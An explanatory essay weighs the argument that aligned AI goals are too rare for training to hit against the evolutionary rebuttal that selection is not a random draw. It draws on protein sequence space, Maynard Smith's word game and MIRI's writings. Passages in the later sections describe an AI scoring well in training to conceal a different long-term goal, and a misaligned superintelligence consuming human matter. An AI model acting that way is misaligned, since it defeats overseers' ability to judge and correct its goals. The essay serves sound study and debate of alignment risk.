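# Evolution's rare targets and the argument that aligned AI goals are too rare to hit

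## Sequence space, selection and the argument from rarity

A counting argument is an argument that an outcome is likely because more possibilities lead to it than to its rivals. An argument from rarity is the reverse, that an outcome is unlikely because few possibilities lead to it. Critics of evolution have long applied this reasoning to proteins, since most of the proteins that chemistry allows would be useless. Some writers on artificial intelligence apply it to the goals of future AI systems. They reason that only a tiny share of the goals a powerful AI could have would be acceptable to the people living alongside it, so training will probably produce one of the others.

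The conclusion is plainly false in biology, because working proteins exist in enormous numbers. Several writers therefore treat evolution as a counterexample to the same argument about AI. Whether it is one depends on how evolution finds rare targets and whether AI training finds aligned goals in a similar way.

### Proteins, genes and mutations

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and most proteins fold into a particular three-dimensional shape. Some proteins form structures such as muscle. Others are enzymes, which carry out the chemical reactions that keep an organism alive. Cells usually build proteins from twenty kinds of amino acid, and their order along the chain largely determines how the protein folds and what it can do.

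A gene is a stretch of DNA that specifies this order. DNA is also a chain, with four kinds of unit called bases. The cell reads a gene in groups of three bases, called codons. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible codons, of which 61 stand for amino acids and 3 are stop signals, according to *Codon* in the US National Human Genome Research Institute's glossary. Since there are only twenty amino acids, most have several codons.

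A mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, such as a copying error. The codon GCA stands for the amino acid alanine. A mutation that changes its last letter to G leaves the protein the same, because GCG also stands for alanine. If the middle letter changes to A instead, the amino acid glutamate replaces alanine at that position. Geneticists call this second kind a missense mutation, and NHGRI's *Missense Mutation* notes that some missense mutations alter the protein's function and others don't.

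### The size of sequence space

A fairly short protein, 100 amino acids long, has 20 options at each position, which gives 20¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10¹³⁰. The set of all possible sequences of a given length is a sequence space. In *Natural selection and the concept of a protein space*, Maynard Smith (1970) arranged the sequences so that two are neighbours if a single amino-acid substitution turns one into the other. He explained the idea with a word game in which a player changes one letter at a time and every intermediate must be a real word, as in WORD, WORE, GORE, GONE, GENE.

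A sequence of 100 amino acids has 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbours that differ from it at one position, since each position could hold any of 19 alternatives. In practice, the genetic code reduces this to roughly 1,000, because changing one base in a codon cannot produce every other amino acid. Although the space is far too big to search exhaustively, no two sequences are more than 100 substitutions apart.

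In *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, Dryden, Thomson and White (2008) calculated a deliberately generous upper limit on the number of protein sequences life has tried. They assumed 10³⁰ bacterial cells with 10⁴ genes each, with every gene unique and replaced by a wholly new one every year for four billion years. That gives 4 × 10⁴³ sequences, or about 3 parts in 10⁸⁷ of the possible sequences of 100 amino acids. The fraction is even smaller for longer proteins. *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, a 2023 review, puts the number of possible sequences for a chain of 300 at 10³⁹⁰.

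Dryden and colleagues think that such numbers mislead. They argue that the exact identity of most amino acids in a protein matters little. If all that counts is whether each one attracts or repels water, the 10¹³⁰ sequences reduce to 2¹⁰⁰ kinds, about 10³⁰, which life could have tried many times over. Theirs is a minority view, but the size of a space is less informative than it seems. The success of a blind search depends on the functional fraction, *f*, which is the share of sequences in the space that perform a stated function at a stated level. Both the function and the level must be stated, since more sequences will do a job poorly than will do it well. Under uniform sampling, where every sequence has the same chance of being drawn, the chance that one draw works is *f*, and the average number of draws needed for the first success is 1/*f*. If one sequence in a million works, the search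 will take a million draws on average, whether the space holds 10³⁰ sequences or 10¹³⁰.

### Selection and fitness landscapes

Evolution starts from the sequences that organisms already carry rather than drawing uniformly from sequence space, and mutation mostly produces close relatives of those sequences. These variants then undergo selection, which is any process that keeps or copies some variants more than others because of how they perform. Small differences in performance compound. Suppose one organism in 10,000 carries a variant that gives it 1% more offspring than the rest. Leaving luck aside, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% each generation. After a thousand generations, the ratio has grown about 21,000-fold, and roughly two thirds of the population carry the variant.

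The starting point matters as much as the compounding. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, an essay against arguments from rarity in both evolution and AI, Gyges gives the example of the proteins that let people see red and green, which are about 96% similar. Assembling the green one from nothing by chance would be extremely improbable, but getting it from the red one takes only modest changes.

A fitness landscape assigns a performance value to every point in a space. The American geneticist Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1932. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, a 2017 paper, recounts that Wright drew networks of gene combinations, which became a surface when the fitness of each combination was added as a height. Selection tends to move a population uphill on this surface, so its shape determines where selection can lead.

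An artificial case shows how much depends on the shape. Let the target be one particular sequence of 100 amino acids, and let a searcher test all 1,900 neighbours of the current sequence, move to the best, and repeat. If the score is the number of positions that match the target, every round gains one match, and the search ends within 100 rounds and 190,000 tests. If instead the score is zero until all 100 positions match, the tests give no direction until the searcher is already one step away, and the search is no better than blind. The target's share of the space is the same in both cases, one in 10¹³⁰. (Evolution has no target sequence to match, so the example illustrates only what the landscape contributes.)

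### How training changes a neural network

Current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. A number called a weight sets the strength of each connection, and together the weights determine the network's output for any input. Developers start with more or less random weights and let an algorithm adjust them, rather than setting them by hand.

The standard algorithm is gradient descent. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the weights it adjusts to knobs. The network produces outputs for a few examples, and the algorithm measures the error, which is how far those outputs are from the desired ones. It then calculates how much the error would change if each weight went up by a tiny amount. If raising one weight by 0.001 would raise the error by 0.002, the algorithm lowers that weight slightly. It raises the weights for which an increase would reduce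 the error, and it moves each weight in proportion to the effect. All the weights change at once, and the cycle repeats with new examples until the error stops falling.

LeCun and colleagues describe the error as a hilly landscape over all possible weight settings, with training as a walk downhill. If height instead represents success, or the training score, then training moves uphill and the landscape closely resembles a fitness landscape. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training for general-purpose systems. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. For a language model, the score at this stage is typically its accuracy in predicting text. In post-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on which answers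 people prefer, or on whether a piece of mathematics or code passes a check.

In evolution, mutations arise regardless of whether they will help, and selection sorts them afterwards, whereas gradient descent calculates a helpful direction before each step. But both proceed in small steps from wherever they are, and neither searches the whole space.

### What it means for an AI to have a goal

Developers build AI agents, systems that act with little human oversight, to pursue goals. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users often specify these goals in ordinary language. The argument from rarity instead concerns what a trained system tends to bring about across many situations, including those for which nobody gave it instructions. In this sense, a system has a goal if its behaviour consistently tends towards some result and adapts when something gets in the way, as a chess program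 finds another line of attack when its opponent blocks the first. A goal is aligned if a capable AI's pursuit of it would be acceptable to the people affected.

Gradient descent adjusts a neural network's weights without explicitly specifying a goal, so people can disagree about what a goal in a network is. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) distinguish two views. According to goal realism, a goal is something real inside the system that explains its behaviour. According to goal reductionism, which they favour, the network learns many habits triggered by different circumstances, and observers summarise those habits by describing the network as having a goal.

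Whether goals are components or summaries affects what should be counted. If they are components, one can imagine listing the possible components and asking what share is aligned. If they are summaries, one would count patterns of behaviour or settings of the weights, and the aligned share of those could be quite different. Chemistry determines which proteins are possible, but there is no agreed list of possible goals, so the claim that aligned goals are a tiny share of them is a judgement that isn't based on a count like 20¹⁰⁰.

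### The inference and its missing premise

The inference under test has three lines:

1. The target is a tiny share of the possibilities.
2. The process yields one of the possibilities.
3. So the process will probably miss the target.

Frank Salisbury, an American plant physiologist, made the biological argument in 1969. As Maynard Smith summarises it, the possible amino-acid sequences outnumber all the proteins that could have existed since life began by many orders of magnitude, so mutation has almost no chance of producing a working protein, and natural selection has nothing to select. The AI version replaces sequences with goals and mutation with training.

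The third line does not follow from the other two. If *p*(*x*) is the chance that the process yields possibility *x*, the chance of hitting the target is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all the possibilities in the target. Under uniform sampling from *N* possibilities, each *p*(*x*) is 1/*N*, so the sum is the target's share of the space. Under other processes, the sum can be anything from 0 to 1. For example, a machine that always produces the same working protein hits the target every time, however rare working proteins are.

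So the argument from rarity also needs the premise that the process samples the possibilities roughly in proportion to their number. If the process gives no possibility more than *k* times its chance under uniform sampling, the chance of a hit is at most *k* times the target's share of the possibilities. If that share is one in a trillion and *k* is a thousand, the chance is still at most one in a billion. The argument therefore still works for a biased process, as long as the bias towards the target is small compared with the target's rarity.

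Belrose and Pope trace the premise to the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. The rule does not suit proteins, because mutation mostly produces neighbours of working proteins, and Maynard Smith pointed out that such a neighbour is almost certainly more likely to work than a sequence picked at random. Gradient descent does not sample uniformly either. It favours high training scores, but a model could score highly with an aligned goal or with some other goal that leads to the same behaviour during training. The dispute is over whether training is biased towards aligned goals, and how strongly.

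Most possible protein sequences do nothing useful. The 2024 study *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes natural proteins as a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, most of which do not even fold stably. But evolution has found working sequences many times, and every living cell depends on many of them.

People draw three different conclusions from a target's rarity. The first is that a process won't hit a small enough target unless someone can aim it very precisely. The second, held by critics such as Gyges, is that selection makes rarity uninformative, because a process that moves step by step through a structured landscape never draws from the whole space. The third is that rarity is still informative, because the smaller the target's share of the space, the more strongly the process must favour it before a hit becomes likely.

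## The case that very rare targets will not be hit

### Genes that must appear whole

Selection can improve a poor enzyme, but only once some version of the enzyme exists. The argument from rarity is therefore strongest for a target that must appear whole, where coming close gives no advantage. Salisbury considered such targets in his 1969 paper in *Nature*, *Natural Selection and the Complexity of the Gene*. Biologists held that chance mutations supply the variants on which selection acts, and also that each gene is a unique sequence. He thought these two ideas were incompatible, because chance would almost never produce such a sequence.

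Salisbury quantified this argument in a 1971 essay for biology teachers, which Ford (2004) reproduced in *Salisbury's Doubts about the Synthesis*. He borrowed a scenario from Norman Horowitz in which the first cells live on nutrients dissolved in the ocean. When one nutrient runs short, a cell with an enzyme that makes it from something still plentiful will outlive the others. Selection would strongly favour that cell, but only once a gene for the enzyme exists.

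A gene for a protein of 300 amino acids has roughly 1,000 bases, so there are 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible genes of that length, or about 10⁶⁰⁰. Salisbury chose assumptions that favoured success. He imagined an ocean two kilometres deep, full of DNA, on each of 10²⁰ planets. Each molecule copied itself a million times a second for four billion years, with one change every time, and no two molecules were ever alike. This yields about 10⁸⁵ different sequences. He supposed that 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible genes would work, a fraction of 10⁻⁵⁰⁰. The expected number of successes is then 10⁸⁵ × 10⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁴¹⁵.

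Salisbury doubted that evolution could produce genes from nothing, but he didn't reject evolution as a whole. He accepted the fossil record, thought it beyond question that selection changes how common genes are, and allowed that slight changes to an existing gene could improve its enzyme. He believed in a Creator but didn't offer this as a scientific answer because he could see no way to test it.

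The weak point in Salisbury's argument is the figure of 10¹⁰⁰ suitable genes, which he chose for the sake of the example. An enzyme might need only a few particular amino acids and tolerate almost anything elsewhere, and Salisbury knew that this would change the result. Henry Quastler had calculated that two amino acids might be enough for an active site, the part of an enzyme that does the chemical work, and that seven should be enough in any case. With seven, about one sequence in a billion would work. Salisbury thought the true number was higher, perhaps 15 or 16, since most enzymes have only one active site and proteins would be covered in them if two amino acids were enough. But even with his estimate of 16, one sequence in 20¹⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁰, would work, so the 10⁸⁵ sequences in his imaginary oceans would include about 10⁶⁴ working ones.

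### The Wistar symposium and intelligent design

Three years before Salisbury's paper, a group of mathematicians and physical scientists had put similar doubts to biologists at the Wistar Institute in Philadelphia. Moorhead and Kaplan (1967) published the proceedings as *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo-Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*. Murray Eden, a professor of electrical engineering at MIT, counted about 10³²⁵ possible proteins of 250 amino acids. By his generous estimate, only 10⁵² protein molecules had ever existed, yet these included every useful protein that life had found. He saw two possible explanations, either that useful proteins are very common or that the space of possible proteins has strong regularities that lead a search to the useful ones. He thought the evidence was against the first.

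Sewall Wright objected that the size of the space was largely irrelevant. In the game of twenty questions, a player can find one answer among about a million with twenty yes-or-no questions, without examining most of the possibilities. Eden replied that short routes through the space exist but that evolution was unlikely to have followed one. His example was haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, which contains two similar kinds of chain. He put the distance between them at 120 mutations and calculated that evolution could cover it in 2.7 million generations by the shortest route, which he found plausible. He expected a wandering route to take many powers of ten longer, but he had no estimate.

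In the discussion after Eden's talk, the geneticist Alex Fraser objected that evolution itself narrows the search to a smaller part of the space, where success is more likely. His students routinely ran selection on computers in spaces of 2³⁰ and 3³⁰ combinations, and he was surprised by how often they got the same answer. Eden agreed that genetic mechanisms constrain the search, but he wanted to know what the constraints were and noted that nobody could run such tests in a space of 2³⁰⁰. His conclusion was milder than Salisbury's. He told Fraser that life's existence proved that some path existed, and that "it is the character of the constraint that makes things possible, not the variation."

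Intelligent-design writers, who hold that a designer is responsible for some features of living things, later made the argument most forcefully about the origin of life. *Evidence for Design in Physics and Biology (2001)* first argues that chance could not have produced the information in living cells. It then argues that natural selection before life is a contradiction in terms, since selection requires something that already reproduces. These writers also draw on experiments by Douglas Axe. According to Dryden and colleagues, Axe pictures sequence space as a desert with a few oases joined by narrow paths.

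The argument is stronger for the origin of life than for later evolution. Maynard Smith answered Salisbury that evolution moves between neighbouring working proteins, but he agreed that the first proteins would be hard to explain if only a minute fraction of sequences had even the slightest activity. Still, a low probability under uniform sampling isn't enough to infer a designer, because chemistry before life may have favoured some sequences over others.

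### Possible minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the AI case in an early and influential 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*. He objected to asking what AIs will do, because the question treats AIs as one kind of thing. All humans share a brain design and so occupy a tiny dot in the space of possible minds, while "AI" covers nearly everything outside the dot. In a passage that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky considers the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify. Any claim that all of these minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one does it has as many chances to be true.

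Yudkowsky concluded that one shouldn't generalise about all minds. His claim that a powerful mind with alien goals can exist doesn't give the probability that anyone will build one. It also doesn't favour misaligned minds, since the same count of possible minds gives aligned minds just as many chances to exist. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry on a reference site Yudkowsky wrote for, similarly concludes that even if most minds seem likely to have some unwelcome property, there may be a special design that lacks it.

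The possibility claim later became known as the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The size of the space of possible minds is a poor proof of it, because a vast space can still exclude things. A commenter on Arbital pointed out that there are infinitely many integers, yet none has two different prime factorisations. Yudkowsky replied that six successive arguments supported the thesis. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* lists them roughly by date and by the strength of the version each supports, starting with the size of mind space. A more direct argument does not depend on the size of that space. A mind that can work out how many paperclips each plan would produce can also search for the plan that produces the most, so an agent could do this simply because it wants paperclips.

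### A goal drawn at random

MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) makes the stronger claim that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people) with a randomly generated utility function would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy. A utility function gives each outcome a number according to how much the agent prefers it. The claim appears under what MIRI calls the complexity of value thesis, not under the orthogonality thesis. The complexity of value thesis holds that even an idealised version of human preferences has high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that the shortest computer program that could produce a complete description of those preferences would be long.

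The more bits it takes to describe a target, the less likely a random string is to match it. If the shortest description of human values took 1,000 bits, a string of 1,000 random bits would match it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The 1,000 bits is only an illustration, and MIRI offers no figure for the real length. An acceptable goal needn't match human values exactly, so the target could be much larger than one string.

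MIRI answers that last point with the fragility of value thesis, which holds that getting a goal system 90% right does not secure 90% of the value. Similarly, someone who dials nine of a phone number's ten digits correctly doesn't reach a person 90% similar to the one they wanted. MIRI imagines aliens who share almost all human values but are much less prone to boredom. They might use most of their computing power to replay a single ideal experience with tiny variations.

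If value is fragile in this way, few goals near the human ones are acceptable, and the target stays small. But fragility concerns how good the outcome would be, and doesn't show that training has no way to approach the target. The enzyme in Salisbury's ocean was hard to find because selection could not act on partial success. A training score, however, could rise steadily as a system's goals came closer to human ones, even if only the last step made the outcome good.

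The remark about a random utility function is also conditional, since MIRI didn't claim that developers would choose goals at random. In the same post, MIRI states that people can build a "Friendly AI", its term for an aligned one, with a lot of work and cleverness. One proposed method is to have the AI work out what people would want if they knew more and understood themselves better, rather than giving it a list of good ideas. MIRI worried about default outcomes because an AI might begin improving itself by methods that fail to preserve its goals, and because less careful projects might finish first. Missing the target would be dangerous because almost any final goal gives an AI a use for matter and energy, including the matter people are made of.

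### The claim that training will miss

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, argues that superintelligent AI would almost certainly cause human extinction if anyone built it in the near future, according to *IABIED Book Review*. Part of the case is that a mature AI's preferences will be complicated and practically impossible to predict. In a sentence that Gyges quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares call these preferences "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained".

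*Why would an AI steer toward anything other…?*, on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, gives this reason: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Suppose developers train an AI to paint a barn red. It might come to like smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and most likely it ends up with a mixture of such drives. All of these produce a red barn in training. When the AI is more capable or its surroundings change, the drives settle into a different balance and can lead to something other than a red barn.

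This is still an argument from numbers, but it counts equally rewarded outcomes rather than possible minds. Training has already eliminated everything that fails to paint the barn. The selection process cannot distinguish between the remaining variants because they perform the same on everything it tests. The argument requires that aligned goals be a small part of this remaining set and that training not strongly favor them over the rest.

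Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim with an example from evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, and they did, but most people don't want as many children as possible. Sperm and egg banks offer the chance of hundreds of offspring, and few people queue for it. In an online poll, the authors offered respondents a million children who would each carry one of the respondent's chromosomes, for a dollar. In genetic terms, this equals about 21,739 ordinary children. Of more than 1,500 people who answered, 48.9% declined. The authors warn against taking the poll too seriously, since Yudkowsky's followers aren't a representative sample and some may have distrusted the "shady superbeing" who made the offer. The sperm bank observation is better evidence, and it shows that a selection process can produce capable minds whose goals differ from what it selected for. One example can't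 show how often that happens, or that gradient descent works the same way.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* gives a more general argument for treating training like a random draw. It argues that rewards can make a smart AI more capable but can't instil chosen final goals in it. An AI pursuing almost any long-term goal has a reason to score well in training, so its score is little evidence of which goal it has. If that is right, training barely raises the chance of an aligned goal above its share of the possibilities, and the argument from rarity applies almost unchanged. This assumes that the AI understands its situation while its goals can still change. But a network may acquire lasting habits and preferences long before it can plan in this way.

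Experimental evidence suggests that good behaviours go together inside a model, as if training had found a general direction of goodness. If Anyone Builds It, in *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, accepts that this may make weaker AIs more useful than expected, but argues that a superintelligence steering hard in that direction would probably not produce a good result. The direction might, for example, give too much weight to social consensus and too little to discovering uncomfortable truths. This argument concerns imperfect proxies, which can fail under strong optimisation even when training has come quite close to its target.

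### Whether the case rests on counting

Gyges maintains that a counting argument has always been the core of MIRI's position. Gyges cites the recurring emphasis on the size of mind space, the 2013 remark about a random utility function, and the phrase "vanishingly unlikely", which Gyges takes as a technical term for effectively zero probability. Gyges argues that such confidence makes sense only if one imagines something like a random draw. Gyges also anticipates the defence that orthogonality concerns only what is possible, and calls it a retreat, saying that its defenders predict near-certain doom and then fall back on this modest claim when challenged.

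The charge fits some of these texts better than others. Gyges quotes the orthogonality thesis and the random-utility remark as one continuous case, but they support different theses, and the post they come from also describes how to build an aligned AI. "Vanishingly unlikely" is an ordinary English phrase as well as a mathematical one. "No matter how it was trained" is harder to defend, because flaws in one training method can't justify a claim about every method. It can be read more charitably, though, since the book's headline prediction covers only AI built "using anything remotely like current techniques".

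Critics also disagree about what the argument rests on. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for supporting their thesis with an analogy to evolution instead of evidence. Gyges finds a better argument in Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, but still classes it as a counting argument. In that essay, Yudkowsky argues that capabilities generalise further than alignment. An AI with false beliefs tends to fail at its tasks, so training corrects the beliefs, but an AI with the wrong goals can perform just as well, so training doesn't correct the goals. The number of possible goals matters here only because the argument first gives a reason why training would not rule out many of them.

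Some people who hold that most goals are misaligned don't much like the term "counting argument", but they defend counting if each possibility is weighted by its probability. They think misaligned goals far outweigh aligned ones under every weighting they consider reasonable, including those that favour simpler goals, as neural networks appear to do. This version of the argument doesn't assume uniform sampling, so its defenders have to show how much weight training gives to each misaligned goal as well as how many there are.

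## The reply that selection makes rarity uninformative

### One working step at a time

Salisbury's imaginary ocean had to produce a whole gene by chance. Maynard Smith answered in *Nature* in 1970 that this is rarely necessary once life has begun, because new genes come from old ones. A copying error gives an organism a second copy of a gene it already has, and the two copies then diverge as mutations accumulate. So we need to explain how one working protein turns into another.

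Maynard Smith had already worked on that problem in *The Limitations of Molecular Evolution* (1962), an essay about what evolution cannot do. His model was the word game that turns WORD into GENE. *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution* recounts that Lewis Carroll published the game in 1879, using HEAD and TAIL. Maynard Smith thought the game's ban on meaningless intermediates nearly held in evolution too. A population can evolve a new protein only through a chain of single changes in which each protein is at least as good as the one before it in some environment.

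Suppose a population has the protein ABCD, and abCD would be better, but neither aBCD nor AbCD works. Selection will usually remove an organism with only one of the two changes before the other can occur. Both changes could happen at once, but if each occurs in one birth in a hundred million, both occur together in one birth in 10¹⁶. If aBCD works as well as ABCD, however, it can spread until millions of organisms carry it, and the other change then has to happen in only one of them. Maynard Smith accepted that double steps through a broken intermediate occasionally occur, but he thought they were too rare to matter much.

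### The condition for a connected network

Suppose *N* sequences are one mutation away from a working protein, and a fraction *f* of them are at least as good in some environment. Then *fN* is the average number of usable next steps. If *fN* is below 1, chains of single mutations soon run out, and working proteins form small, isolated groups. If it is above 1, chains branch faster than they end, and many working proteins join into one network that evolution can cross.

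For a protein of 100 amino acids, *N* is about 1,000, so *f* must exceed about 1/1,000. This condition applies only to the neighbours of working proteins. In 1962, Maynard Smith used *f* for the share of all possible sequences that work, which made the condition far more demanding because about 10¹²⁷ of the 10¹³⁰ sequences of that length would have had to work. By 1970 he had redefined *f* as the share of neighbours that work, and he wrote that the share across the whole space was probably much lower.

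A made-up protein shows how far apart the two shares can be. Suppose it works whenever 50 of its 100 positions hold particular amino acids, whatever the other 50 hold. Only one sequence in 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, works. But changes at the 50 free positions do no harm, so half of every working sequence's neighbours also work. A blind search would never find this protein, but a population that already had it could evolve through an immense number of versions.

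Protein engineers rely on this kind of clustering. According to *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering*, they can start with a protein that has a little of the activity they want and look for improvements nearby.

Maynard Smith assumed that evolution had happened through natural selection or genetic drift (the random rise and fall of variants that make no difference to survival), and he worked out what proteins must then be like, without measuring *f*. In 1962 he left open one alternative, that some stretches of DNA mutate unusually fast and code for nothing essential, so that several changes could occur together. By 1970 he could cite evidence that many amino-acid substitutions make little or no difference to a protein. He also agreed with Salisbury that genes cannot be as unique as Salisbury's calculation required.

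### Working proteins that evolution cannot reach

Even when *fN* is above 1, some working proteins remain on islands. An editor's note to the 1962 essay gives a formula for their share, *p*:

*p* = exp[(*p* − 1)*fN*]

The formula comes from following every chain of single changes that starts at a working protein and passes only through working proteins. The protein is on an island if all these chains eventually die out, and *p* is the chance that they do. If the protein has *k* working neighbours, the chains through all *k* must die out, which has probability *p* to the power *k*. When working sequences are scattered at random, *k* follows a Poisson distribution with average *fN*. Averaging that probability over the possible values of *k* gives the formula.

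One can solve the equation by starting with *p* = 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the right-hand side. With *fN* = 2, this gives 0.135, then 0.177, then 0.193, and it settles at 0.20. So if each working protein has two usable neighbours on average, a fifth of all working proteins are out of reach. The share is 0.42 at *fN* = 1.5, 0.82 at *fN* = 1.1, and 1 at *fN* = 1 or below, because there is then no large network to belong to. Evolution could therefore work well in a space where it could never reach four fifths of the useful proteins. Maynard Smith compared the unreachable proteins to the wheel, a useful device that animals have not evolved.

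The formula assumes that working sequences are scattered at random, but they need not be. English words aren't. In the word game, 2,268 of the 2,405 four-letter words belong to one connected network (Smerlak 2021, *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk*). A four-letter string has 100 neighbours, and about 0.5% of all four-letter strings are words, so random scatter would give each word only about half a neighbour on average, too few to connect most words into one network. The expected neighbours and percentages in the table below are calculated from Smerlak's counts.

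| Word length | Words | Share of all strings | Expected neighbours under random scatter | Words in the largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 621 | 3.5% | 2.7 | 97% |
| 4 | 2,405 | 0.53% | 0.53 | 94% |
| 5 | 4,753 | 0.04% | 0.05 | 76% |
| 6 | 7,763 | 0.0025% | 0.004 | 43% |
| 7 | 10,926 | 0.00014% | 0.0002 | 19% |

Words share spelling patterns, so a word's neighbours are much more likely to be words than random strings are. But most seven-letter words lie outside the largest network, and Maynard Smith said that eight-letter words form small isolated islands. He thought proteins must resemble four-letter words in this respect.

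A connecting path also doesn't guarantee that a population will take it. Smerlak simulated populations of 1,000 words in which every word was equally fit and every non-word died. Within 10,000 generations, GENE almost always evolved from WORD. ARTS rarely evolved from OPUS, although a path of four changes joins them. When many variants coexist, those with many working neighbours leave more surviving descendants, so the population gathers in the well-connected middle of the network and rarely follows a narrow path out. A population of 100 was more likely to reach ARTS than one of 1,000.

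The path becomes harder still when some words are fitter than others. Ogbunugafor and Hartl (2016), in *A New Take on John Maynard Smith's Concept of Protein Space*, used a word's frequency in books as its fitness. Their simulated populations left WORD but stopped at WERE, which is more common than all its neighbours, so any further step would lower fitness. Fitness can also change with the environment. In books from 1800, GENE could become BIRD through BENE, BEND and BIND, with each word more common than the last. After biologists coined "gene" in 1909, the word became so common that by 1950 the first step of this route lowered fitness.

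These word games illustrate the argument but are not evidence about proteins. Hampton (2014), in *The New View of Proteins*, reports the objection that the analogy assumes what it needs to prove, because a player who starts from SYZYGY can't make a single move. He also describes some laboratory enzymes that changed their function through single mutations and one for which researchers found no such route. According to *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap*, it is still hard to measure how far the network of working proteins extends.

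### Equal rarity and unequal difficulty

The earlier example had a single target sequence of 100 amino acids and a searcher that tested all 1,900 neighbours before every move. Mutation is less systematic, so suppose that each trial picks one site at random and puts a random amino acid there. Selection keeps each correct amino acid once it is in place.

If all 100 sites start out wrong, one trial in 20 succeeds at first, because any site will do and one of the 20 amino acids is right. When only one site is still wrong, a trial succeeds only if it picks both that site and the right amino acid, which happens once in 2,000 trials. On average, the whole search takes 20 × 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) trials. The sum in brackets is about 5.19, so the total is about 10,400 trials, half of them spent on the last seven sites. If selection favors only the complete sequence, the search takes about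 10¹³⁰ trials.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, made a similar calculation for whole genomes. They imagined 20,000 genes that each need a better version, with a 1 in 40 chance per gene of finding it in each round. Finding all of them in the same round would take about 40²⁰⁰⁰⁰ rounds. If evolution keeps each improvement as it appears, they estimate it would take about 390. They point out that a population does not lose a better gene for the eye when a better gene for the liver spreads.

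Both examples assume a very helpful landscape. Every correct site counts on its own, selection acts on every gain, and no gain is ever lost. Suppose instead that the 100 sites form 20 blocks of five, and selection favors a block only when all five sites are right. If each trial redraws one whole block, the search takes about 230 million trials. With ten blocks of ten, it takes about 3 × 10¹⁴. The target is equally rare in every version, but the search becomes hopeless as more sites have to come out right by chance at the same time.

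The objection that a landscape rewarding every correct site already contains the answer is about where helpful landscapes come from. It doesn't justify inferring failure from rarity.

### Applying the reply to AI

In a 2026 essay, Gyges applies this reply to AI, calling the case for inevitable catastrophe "logically the same argument" as the creationist one, with the same mistake of treating a search as a random draw. A real random draw would be an untrained network with random weights, and such networks produce nothing useful.

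Gyges finds the same mistake in other arguments about computing. The No Free Lunch theorems of 1997 prove that any two search algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems. The choice of algorithm still matters in practice because the problems people want solved are not a random sample, and many resemble each other. Gyges also criticises a 2024 paper by van Rooij and colleagues, who wrote that human-like intelligence is intractable to achieve by learning from data and noted that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10²⁷⁰ possible situations. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that no sensible algorithm would consider. This deals with the number, which van Rooij and colleagues offered as an illustration, but not with their formal proof.

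As for AI goals, Gyges argues that developers start their search from where they already are. They train new systems on data that people produced, and these systems resemble earlier ones that researchers can study. On this view, the outcome depends on which minds developers can reach from there and whether they know enough to choose a good path. Gyges draws on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, which argues that similar counting would wrongly predict that trained networks fail on new examples.

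One participant in a 2026 forum exchange used legs as an example. Of all the genomes that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would presumably specify something like a blob of brain, and only a vanishingly small fraction would specify legs. Legs are common anyway because they help animals move about and selection has favoured them, so someone who only counted genomes would wrongly expect intelligent animals to have no legs.

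The example refutes the inference from rarity, but wheels are also rare among possible bodies, and animals do not have them. Counting genomes therefore cannot show whether evolution will produce legs or wheels. That depends on which small changes lead towards each and whether those changes help the animal along the way. The participant who gave the example concluded only that nobody knows how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces AIs that don't kill people.

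It is also unclear what drawing a goal at random would mean. Bertrand's paradox illustrates the difficulty. It concerns a triangle with equal sides whose corners lie on a circle, and a random chord, which is a straight line joining two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Likewise, the share of aligned goals may depend on what one counts. Another participant replied that the share would be tiny under almost any method not designed to favour human values. That may well be true, but it gives only the odds before training, and the same participant accepted that most of the work lies in finding out how training changes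 them.

### How far the comparison goes

Maynard Smith knew that evolution had produced many different proteins, so he could infer that usable paths between them existed. The AI version of his reply lacks this support, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence with aligned goals. Today's systems show where some steps have led, but later steps may be different.

Gyges's case for a good path rests mainly on the human origin of training data and targets. Gyges accepts that some targets, such as pure mathematics, contain little or nothing about human values, and that a system trained only on these would learn few human values. Current general-purpose systems get a mix of both kinds of training, since developers pre-train them on human text and then often reward them for mathematics or code that passes a check. Gyges also acknowledges that a target full of human concerns can still be bad,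 because some values that concern humans would harm them.

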